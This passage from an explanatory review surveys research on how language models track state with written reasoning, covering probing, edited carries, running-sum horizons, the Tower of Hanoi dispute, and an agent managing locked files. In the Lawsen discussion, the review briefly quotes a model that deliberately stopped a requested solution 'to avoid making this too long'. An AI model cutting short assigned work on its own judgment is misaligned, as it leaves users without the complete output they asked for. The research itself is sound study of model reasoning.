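Accuracy fell to nearly random when the researchers blocked the attention route that either head focuses on, but stayed perfect when they blocked every other route. The circuit also transferred between tasks. A model that had learned to copy its input could solve parity after the researchers retrained only the part of the second layer that combines state and event.

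With small internal vectors and inputs of up to 32 bits, models that answered parity questions directly did better than those that wrote out the steps. Cabannes and colleagues say this is because working out which input item comes next is harder than adding up a few bits.

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied how a model combines the state with the event. They trained GPT-2-like models from scratch to track five objects through rearrangements, with 60 possible states and 60 possible events. A finite state automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for every pair of state and event. This task has 3,600 such pairs, and 60 of them lead to any given state.

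The researchers found something close to this rule in the neurons of the last few layers. They matched 90% of the neurons in the final layer to a particular next state. Pairs that led to the same state activated almost the same neurons, while pairs that led to different states activated almost entirely different ones.

They then put wrong states into the written steps. An error before the most recent step made almost no difference, but an error in the most recent step reduced the accuracy of the next one to 1.7%. In this task, two different states followed by the same event always lead to different results, so a model that relies on the last written state can't recover from such an error.

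That reliance depended on training. After Zhang and colleagues trained a model on examples with this kind of error, it gave the correct next state 89.6% of the time. Probes could now read the true previous state from its activations even though the written word was wrong. The researchers propose that the model retrieves the true state from activations at the previous step. If so, the same architecture can carry the state in its written tokens or partly in its activations.

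### Editing a carry

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) made similar edits in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model they had trained further on two tasks, long multiplication and finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. They changed one number in the model's working, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

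In 8493 × 7, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes the digit 1 and carries 2. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451. It used the edited number as a program uses the current value of a variable.

The edits didn't always work. When the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still wrote the correct product, apparently because it copies a number when it multiplies by 1. Shortcuts like this accounted for the largest group of failed edits in multiplication, where edits succeeded much less often than in the grid task. A written value can therefore be part of the state for one calculation but have no effect on another, even within the same working.

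Models trained on worked solutions without labels such as "carry" and "digit" did about as well as those trained with the labels. When the researchers replaced the written digits with special tokens that each held a result as a vector, accuracy in multiplication hardly changed, although it fell by 9% on one size of grid. But when they merged neighbouring grid results so that each token required up to three times as much calculation, accuracy on larger numbers dropped almost to zero. The models could use different formats for the state, but they could do only a limited amount of calculation between one recorded result and the next.

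### A short planning horizon

Even if a model writes out its steps, its activations might already contain the final answer, in which case the steps would contribute little to it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, using Qwen3-32B, which has a thinking mode, and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to reason on their 12 tasks. At each reasoning token, they used probes to try to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

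In one task, the models must say whether a certain digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a string. Both models count through the string in writing. After the second-to-last digit, the probes gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 on both models, which is about chance. After the last digit, this rose to 0.94 on Qwen3-32B and 0.97 on the smaller model. The whole string was in the question, so with one digit left the models needed only one more composition to get the answer, but the probes showed no sign that they had done it in advance.

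For questions about general knowledge and common sense, by contrast, the probes could often detect a rough indication of the answer within the first few tokens, although it was less accurate than the model's direct answer. Xu and colleagues used this signal to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning. At a strict setting, the model skipped reasoning on 16% of the common-sense questions and none of the counting questions, with almost no loss of accuracy overall. Low-effort scores on common-sense and counting questions therefore probably mean different things.

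This study used probes without interventions. It supports the view that a full-size model tracks state through its written counting, but it can't rule out that the answer was present earlier in a form the probes couldn't read.

### State in a recurrent vector

A model can also carry state in vectors instead of written tokens. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) built a model that updates a state as it reads the question in short chunks. After each chunk, a small added module generates a brief thought, such as "heads" after a coin flip. Another module compresses the thought into a fixed-size set of vectors, which the model adds to the input of the next chunk. The thought itself never joins the text that the main network reads, so the vectors carry the state from chunk to chunk. The method still uses tokens, because the vectors come from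 thoughts in words, which the model learns to generate from correct examples.

The researchers compared this method, called Thinking States, with written reasoning and direct answers in versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small pretrained model. The two tasks were to follow a coin through a series of flips and to follow several variables through assignments such as "b = b + a". All the models reached 100% accuracy at the sequence lengths they had trained on. The table shows their accuracy on longer sequences, up to 100 events.

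| Task | Longest training sequence | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Thinking States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 10 | 54.7% | 12.4% | 98.4% |
| Coin flips | 20 | 57.5% | 38.1% | 99.0% |
| Coin flips | 40 | 59.6% | 64.4% | 100.0% |
| Variables | 10 | 2.2% | 6.8% | 33.8% |
| Variables | 20 | 2.2% | 35.5% | 87.2% |
| Variables | 40 | 2.2% | 87.8% | 97.7% |

The vectors did better than written reasoning in every row. Guessing the coin would give 50%, so the written reasoning that scored 12.4% must have failed systematically. One possible cause is that a model that reasons after the question has to find each flip in a list longer than any it has trained on, while Thinking States updates the state as each flip arrives. Zhang and colleagues' models had similar trouble with length. They were trained on sequences of up to 20 events, and their accuracy fell from 99% at 20 events to 24%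 at 24 events and zero at 30.

On school mathematics problems, written reasoning was still well ahead. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Amos and colleagues measured accuracy of 60.5% for written reasoning, 42.2% for Thinking States and 34.1% for direct answers. In many of these problems the question comes only in the last sentence, and by then Thinking States may have calculated the wrong quantity. When the researchers repeated the question at the start of the problems Thinking States had got wrong, its overall accuracy rose to 48.7%.

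## Text tasks run with and without written reasoning

Text tasks don't test perception. Researchers can also use them to study large commercial models whose activations they can't read, by comparing scores with and without written reasoning.

### Swaps described in words

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, wrote two text versions of the shell game. In LinearWorld, three people stand in a line and swap places, and the question is whether one person is now to the left or right of another. In HandSwap, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and pairs of them exchange what they are holding. HandSwap is closer to the original game because the text names the people in each exchange but never the object that moves. A third task uses switches that turn lights on and off.

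For each task, the researchers generated 50 sequences of ten events and asked the models about the state before the first event and after each event. Nearly all the models got the initial state right, so they understood the descriptions. The table shows accuracy on LinearWorld, where guessing gives about 50%.

| Model | Written reasoning | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
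| GPT-3.5 | No | 95% | 54% | 48% | 45% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 97% | 85% | 56% | 45% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | No | 100% | 82% | 54% | 66% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 96% | 86% | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | No | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

On HandSwap without written reasoning, Llama 3 70B was always right after one swap, right 58% of the time after two, and close to the chance level of one in three from the third onwards. Reasoning let it track the swaps where it had otherwise been guessing. GPT-3.5 gained less from reasoning, which kept it above chance for about one more swap.

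GPT-4o didn't need written reasoning on LinearWorld. This fits the theory that a model of ordinary depth can compose ten swaps of three objects in one pass. However, the researchers extracted the final label from each reply automatically, so GPT-4o's score without reasoning would include any replies in which it wrote out steps unprompted. All the models in the study are old, and the best of them already scored at the ceiling, so finding the limits of stronger models requires a longer task.

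### A running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task that can be made any length. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The model then receives some of the words and has to keep a running total of their values, which is the state. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the total after these two words is 57. If the next two are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), it falls to −39. At each step, the model has to look up one value and add it to the total.

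A model can fail a long task because it lacks some fact, can't work out what to do, or makes a slip along the way. The researchers rule out the first two causes by supplying the dictionary, which contains all the knowledge the model needs, and the list of words, which is a complete plan. The task therefore tests how well the model carries out a plan, which they call execution.

Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps a model could execute before giving a single answer by finding the longest list of words for which it gave the correct total at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model they tested managed more than six steps. These models included Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3, which failed to reach four. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed over 100. Of the other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached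 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These are 2025 models, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of current ones. The two DeepSeek models make the fairest comparison because they are closely related, though R1 also had extra training in reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a transformer could in principle look up all the values at once and add them in parallel. The theoretical limit therefore does not explain the failures without reasoning. Because a model could learn to do much longer sums in a single pass, the researchers warn that their single-answer test may not stay useful.

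They added a version in which each word stands for a two-by-two table of numbers (a matrix) and the model must multiply the matrices in order. It is believed that a model with a fixed number of layers can't compute long products of this kind. Without reasoning, none of the models could multiply even two matrices. But multiplying two matrices takes only eight multiplications and four additions, most of which can be done in parallel, so this failure doesn't demonstrate the theoretical limit either.

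In other checks, models were almost perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly over many turns. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The researchers conclude that the difficulty comes from managing the state while also retrieving information.

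Extra computation helped much less when it ran in parallel than when it went into written reasoning. Sampling many direct answers from Gemma 3 12B and taking the most common one helped only slightly, even though the samples used as many tokens in total as written reasoning would have. The benefit of writing therefore depends on later tokens being able to use earlier ones.

Qwen3 models sometimes wrote their working in the answer space, as in "39 + 51 = 90", even when the instructions allowed only a final number. Sinha and colleagues counted these replies as errors, so some of the Qwen3 failures when run without written reasoning were failures to follow the format.

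### From error rate to task length

Small differences in accuracy per step can produce large differences in the length of task a model can complete. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes $H$ steps without an error with probability

$$p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^H.$$

To find the length at which the success rate falls to some level $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms of both sides. This gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, and so

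$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a success rate of one half, $\ln s$ is −0.693. A model with $p = 0.99$ has an $\ln p$ of −0.01005 and a horizon of about 69 steps. A model with $p = 0.999$ has a horizon of about 693 steps. The second model would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

The formula can also be solved for the error rate. If it applied to the single-answer results, where $s = 0.8$, the error rates for the longest lists would be as follows.

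| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| Best result without reasoning | 6 | 1 in 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

These rates are only illustrations, because real models don't satisfy the assumptions. In a separate experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and asked for the new total each time, without reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns kept falling as the conversation went on, which is inconsistent with a constant $p$.

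### Models that follow their own mistakes

The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. They considered two explanations for the falling accuracy. Longer conversations might be harder whatever they contain, or a model might make more errors after seeing its own earlier ones.

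To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more mistakes to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. The largest models they tested, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but mistakes in the history still lowered their accuracy.

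The errors are therefore not independent, although the formula assumes they are. But self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon as the researchers define it, because the horizon ends at the first mistake, and until then the model has no earlier mistakes to influence it. The first mistake must come from something else, such as the length of the conversation. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where a model could recover from one error but instead makes several.

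Qwen3 models with thinking on didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the conversation. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so the models apparently didn't use this written record of the state. By contrast, the small models that Zhang and colleagues trained on rearrangements nearly always went wrong after an error in the latest written state.

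Writing out reasoning doesn't by itself prevent self-conditioning. When Gemma 3 models were told to think step by step, errors in their earlier reasoning and answers still lowered their accuracy. The old reasoning stayed in the conversation during this test because the models stopped writing out steps without it. Telling models to check their previous total didn't fully solve the problem, but models without reasoning did better when they could see only the most recent turns. The improvement with thinking may therefore come partly from what the software leaves out of the conversation.

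### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Sinha and colleagues designed their task partly in response to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple that had started a public argument a few months earlier. The paper tested models on four puzzles that could be made harder by adding pieces. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each added disk roughly doubles its length.

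Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The models without thinking did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, but thinking helped on somewhat harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to zero with or without thinking. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were far from their token limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning.

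Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. In River Crossing, one of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple researchers counted every failure on these versions against the models. Lawsen also argued that a full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi could exceed the models' output limits, and quoted a model that deliberately stopped "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

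The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues limited the puzzle to five pairs or fewer in a revised version of their paper. The argument about length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, solutions for up to 12 disks fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens, but most of the models collapsed before nine. Lawsen acknowledges this in his corrected version and suggests that models stop early because they wrongly estimate how much they can write. That doesn't explain why, with eight disks, which require 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40.

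Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at about eight disks, but it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest solvable version of River Crossing had five pairs and a boat for three, because that setup allows far fewer safe crossings. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. One of the most dramatic failures in the original paper also came partly from puzzles that had no solution.

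### Slips in execution

Sinha and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors in execution. The models often follow the correct plan for dozens of moves before going wrong, so they evidently have the plan, and longer tasks give them more chances to make a mistake. Under the formula, the success rate could fall sharply as disks are added. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 88% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with seven disks, 60% with nine, 36% with ten and only 2% with twelve.

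A sudden collapse is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a general method. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) found similar collapses on nine puzzles with newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy often fell by more than half beyond a certain puzzle size. The paper interprets abrupt declines as a sign of pattern matching, assuming that algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually. But it also includes the formula for compounding errors, which predicts a steep decline for any solver with a small, constant error rate.

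A constant error rate doesn't fit the data very well either. At a constant rate, a model that typically goes wrong around move 40 should fail about half of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also lasted more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, so unlucky sampling can't be the main cause, and some steps must be harder than others.

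Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, supplied the strategy in the prompt and used a separate model call for each step. Each call received only the current position and had to return one move and the resulting position, so the text passed between calls was the whole state. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. Asking several times and taking a vote can remove most errors of this kind. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used single-step calls and voting to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves.

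The same method failed on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers must swap sides along a row with one empty cell. At low reasoning effort, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most steps. But each got a few steps wrong more than half the time, o4-mini starting at 12 checkers a side and GPT-5.2 at 15. Voting doesn't help on these steps because the wrong answer tends to win. The hard steps differed between models, so their difficulty doesn't come from the puzzle alone.

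When the models made errors, they had usually chosen a legal and sensible move but written down the new position incorrectly. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave out one red checker from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 added an extra blue one. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, most errors were in choosing the move. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers would help, but they didn't test it. A written state is useful only if the model can write it accurately, which can depend on the notation.

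Their own method, LEAD, gives the models a little more context. When the votes on a step disagree, the model also works out the next eight steps from both the current position and the previous one, and the program combines the overlapping predictions. On puzzles with 13 checkers a side, which take 195 moves, o4-mini solved 76% with LEAD and none with ordinary voting. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 a side, which take 323 moves. The models could therefore execute much longer solutions than the original collapse suggested, but they needed an outside program to organise the work.

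*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that the number of reasoning tokens Gemini 3 Pro used on a planning task rose in proportion to the complexity of the plan. We would expect this if each step needs about the same amount of writing. It doesn't establish that the tokens contain the state, because the evidence about their content comes from summaries.

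### When longer reasoning lowers the score

More reasoning doesn't always raise accuracy, even on tasks that involve state. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models on three benchmarks for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or feel. HiToM uses stories in which people move an object and leave the room one after another. A question may ask where the object really is, or where one person thinks another thinks it is, with up to four levels of belief. The state includes what each person last saw. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, emotions and intentions.

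| Models compared (without → with reasoning) | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69% → 55% | 78% → 75% | 76% → 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% → 48% | 71% → 65% | 67% → 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59% → 68% | 73% → 71% | 75% → 78% |

On HiToM questions about the object's real location, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 98% without reasoning. The stories name the object whenever someone moves it, so a model only has to find the last move. This kind of lookup doesn't work on HandSwap, which may be why Llama 3 70B failed there after so few exchanges. The largest difference between the DeepSeek models was on questions with four levels of belief, where V3 scored 61% and R1 scored 20%.

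The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on HiToM also fell, from 84% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69% at the highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms complex social reasoning, because a model can't check its intermediate steps as it can in mathematics and may abandon a correct first impression.

At least some of these results may have a simpler explanation. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, for every model that allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at that length, so many of them could be replies that were cut off before the model answered. High effort would also have made o3 more likely to reach the limit.

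Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48% to 71%, above the 56% it scored without reasoning. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step also raised its score, from 67% to 72%. Some written reasoning evidently helps with these stories, as long as the model reaches an answer.

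The output limit may not explain everything. On ToMATO, Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher with a cap on its reasoning than without one, but no higher than when it answered directly. The answer options also affected scores on HiToM. When Gong and colleagues removed them, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 55% to 69%, while Qwen3-8B's score without reasoning fell from 56% to 51%. They found that reasoning models often searched for reasons to choose one of the options instead of following the story from the beginning. Much of the models' long output in those cases did not track who had seen what.

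## Experiments that change or replace the reasoning text

Written reasoning stores intermediate results. It also adds forward passes, which do some computation even if the tokens they produce are meaningless. Either effect could explain why a model scores higher with reasoning.

Researchers can change or replace the reasoning text to test whether a model benefits from its content or from the extra computation. If a row of dots helps as much as real reasoning, the benefit comes from extra computation. If altering the reasoning changes the answer, the answer depends on the content. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with filler. Newer experiments also give a model reasoning that it wrote for a different problem.

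### An agent in a small file system

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two models manage a simulated file system with three log files and a report. The model issues one command per turn, for up to eight turns. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first message states whether each file is locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background process flips the lock of a random file. The system reports which file changed, but not whether it is now locked.

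If beta.log starts locked, the process's first flip unlocks it and the second locks it again. This is the coin-flip task with four coins, except that the model can also lock and unlock files itself. In theory, a single forward pass can handle so few flips. The model can also use a turn to check a lock. All messages and commands stay in the prompt, so the model always has enough information to work out the state.

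The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small open-weight models that can each reason or answer directly with the same weights. They varied whether the model reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt. They looked at every attempt to move or delete a file that had not yet reached the archive. The table shows the share of these attempts that targeted a locked file.

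| Model and episode length | No reasoning | Reasoning, only commands kept | Reasoning, commands and short replies kept | Reasoning, everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | 22.8% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | 15.2% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | 28.5% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

For Qwen3-8B in short episodes, generating new reasoning at each turn lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Also keeping the old reasoning lowered it by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. In the sixteen-turn episodes, which had seven flips, keeping the old reasoning lowered the rate by 2.8 points. Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in 44% of short episodes without reasoning and in about 75% with it, so the models weren't avoiding violations by doing nothing.

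When earlier reasoning was kept in context, Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters per turn instead of 8,300, with a similar violation rate. With retention, Qwen3.5-9B completed the task more often (65% versus 53%), mainly because the report was more often locked at the end.

Earlier reasoning also helped when a model could not reason at the current turn. The researchers took 400 saved decisions per model and asked for the next command without new reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B made 9.75 violations per 100 decisions when the prompt contained only its earlier commands, and 1.25 when its earlier reasoning was included. Part of this drop was due to caution, because the model also made fewer correct moves with its earlier reasoning than when it reasoned at the current turn.

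### Notes that go out of date

Mouseli and Moayedi tested what happens when the state changes after the model has written a note about it. They found points in saved episodes where the model's last note about a file was correct, such as "beta.log is unlocked". They then ran the next turn in two versions that differed only in whether the system announced a flip of that file. The table shows how often each model moved the file, across 75 cases per model in which the note was "unlocked".

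| Model | Reasons before the command | No flip, so moving is safe | Flip, so moving breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 40 | 1 |

Without reasoning, the flip hardly changed what Qwen3-8B did. When the researchers removed its notes, the model moved the file in only 10 cases, with or without the flip. The note had made the model more likely to move the file, and it had the same effect after the note became wrong.

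New reasoning helped both models respond, but Qwen3-8B still made 21 unsafe moves. In all of them, the process had flipped the same file earlier in the episode. In eleven, the model wrote that the process had flipped the file "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked. The model had the events in front of it and was reasoning in writing, but it worked out their combined effect incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment, numbering the announcements and adding a sentence explaining that each was a separate event reduced unsafe moves from 26 to 13. These labels had no clear effect without reasoning.

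The researchers also asked the model directly whether a given file was locked. Across random pairs of one locked and one unlocked file, they measured how often the model favoured "locked" more strongly for the locked one. Guessing would score 50%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 99% if no flip had occurred since the text last stated whether the file was locked. After an odd number of flips it scored only 28%, because it favoured the outdated value. With its own reasoning, this rose to 77%, so written reasoning does update the state for this model. Qwen3.5-9B stayed at 56% with or without reasoning, although its commands improved.

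### Dots, borrowed reasoning and a correct table

A model that reasons also runs many more forward passes, so these results don't separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of the extra computation. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore took 400 saved prompts per model and placed different text before the command. One version used as many dots as the model's own reasoning had tokens. Another used reasoning that the model had written in a different episode, and a third used a correct table of every file's lock and location. The entries below are attempts on locked files out of all attempts.

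| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Dots | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| Correct table | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots had no measurable effect. Reasoning from another episode, which is fluent and on topic but describes the wrong files, didn't lower the rate of violations per attempt either. The benefit evidently depends on the information the reasoning contains about the current episode.

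More surprisingly, the table didn't reduce the number of violations. If reasoning helped only by carrying the state, a perfect statement of the state should have replaced it. The table did lower the violation rate per attempt. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 49% to 32%, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 40% to 16%. But both models attempted far more moves. With the table, Qwen3-8B checked locks 18 times instead of 155, issued 148 move commands instead of 79, and often moved files that the table listed as locked. The models answered questions about the locks almost perfectly when the table was there, so they could read it.

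The model's own reasoning must therefore be working out which commands the rules allow, as well as stating the locks. In the full episodes without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 112 violations on log files, and in 106 of them the text had last described the file as locked and no flip had followed. Avoiding those 106 required no updating. Most of the drop from 22.8% to about 2% thus reflects better use of known facts, so the experiment as a whole is weaker evidence about state tracking than its design suggests. The tests with outdated notes and flipped locks are better evidence.

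The table may also have been less useful because neither model was likely to have seen a table in that position during training. A model might make better use of the same facts written in its usual style.

### Commands that follow the wrong reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi also made pairs of episodes that differed only in the initial lock of one file. They let the model reason about each version, then swapped the two pieces of reasoning. Both pieces concern the same files, so a difference in the command most likely comes from the reasoning about the lock and what to do next. A token limit cut off nearly a quarter of Qwen3-8B's pieces of reasoning.

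With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when the file was unlocked and never when it was locked. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B, using its own reasoning, moved the unlocked file in 41 of 104 pairs and never moved the locked one, but it moved the locked file in 41 pairs when given the reasoning for the unlocked version. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the lock in the actual history affected the decision to move the file in at most two pairs, even though the correct information was still in the prompt.

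The researchers then repeated the swap but flipped the file's lock state between the opening message and the decision, so that copying the opening value would give the wrong answer. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 of 122 pairs when it was locked and in 4 when it was unlocked, the opposite of the correct pattern. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. With the swapped reasoning, those counts were 39 and 4. Reasoning cut Qwen3.5-9B's unsafe moves from 98 to 7 of 303 pairs, but the model also seldom moved the unlocked file, and swapping made little difference. The evidence that commands follow reasoning about a changed state therefore comes from one model.

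Changing only the statements about the lock altered the decision in just one pair. In one edited example, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still included a later note not to touch it, and the model left the file alone. By contrast, when Zhu and colleagues changed a carry, the product changed too, probably because they had deleted everything after the carry and the model had to calculate onwards from the new value. In the file system experiment, the plan based on the old value was still there, so the model could follow it. When an edit has no effect, it may only be because the model has already used the original value and written down the result.

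### Filler tokens in large models

Models with eight and nine billion parameters gained nothing from dots on the file-system task, but recent work has found that some larger models do benefit from filler on other tasks. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues reported that two earlier studies, one by Lanham and colleagues, had found no benefit for commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common question-answering and mathematics tests.

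In the 3SUM experiments described earlier, a small transformer scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them. The 100% score required special training data, in which half the examples showed a worked solution whose parts could be computed in parallel. A model trained on dots alone stayed at about 71%. In eight of nine training runs, worked solutions in which each step depended on the last didn't help models use dots. The steps in ordinary written reasoning mostly depend on earlier ones too, so there was little reason to expect large models to learn to use dots.

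Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that some models could make use of added text that contained no reasoning. He gave models ten solved examples and asked for an immediate numerical answer. The prompt gave the problem alone, the problem followed by filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300, or the problem repeated several times. One test set had 907 fairly easy competition problems, and the other had generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations.

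| Model | Task | No extra text | Counting as filler | Repeated problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Competition | 46–47% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Arithmetic | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Arithmetic | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% |

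The type of filler hardly mattered for Opus 4.5, which solved 50% of the competition problems with dots and 51% with 300 words of dummy Latin. Accuracy rose with the amount of filler, then levelled off and sometimes fell. With 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems, so the gain from filler was about an eighth of the gain from reasoning.

Many models gained little or nothing. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear improvement on arithmetic from filler or repeats, and Qwen3-235B improved on the competition problems with repeats but not with filler. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell by more than 20 points with filler, even though the model gained from filler on competition problems and from repeats on both. Greenblatt doesn't explain the drop. His Gemini results are also harder to interpret as direct answers because users can't turn off thinking in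 that model.

A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that the prompt wording might explain the gains. His instructions told the model that it would get filler "to give you extra space to process the problem", which might signal that a correct answer was especially important. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 and found that the gain came from the filler tokens rather than the promise of them. When he promised filler but didn't supply it, accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as with no filler. When he supplied the filler numbers without the explanation, it was 50.4%, and when he called them "distractor tokens", it was 51.1%.

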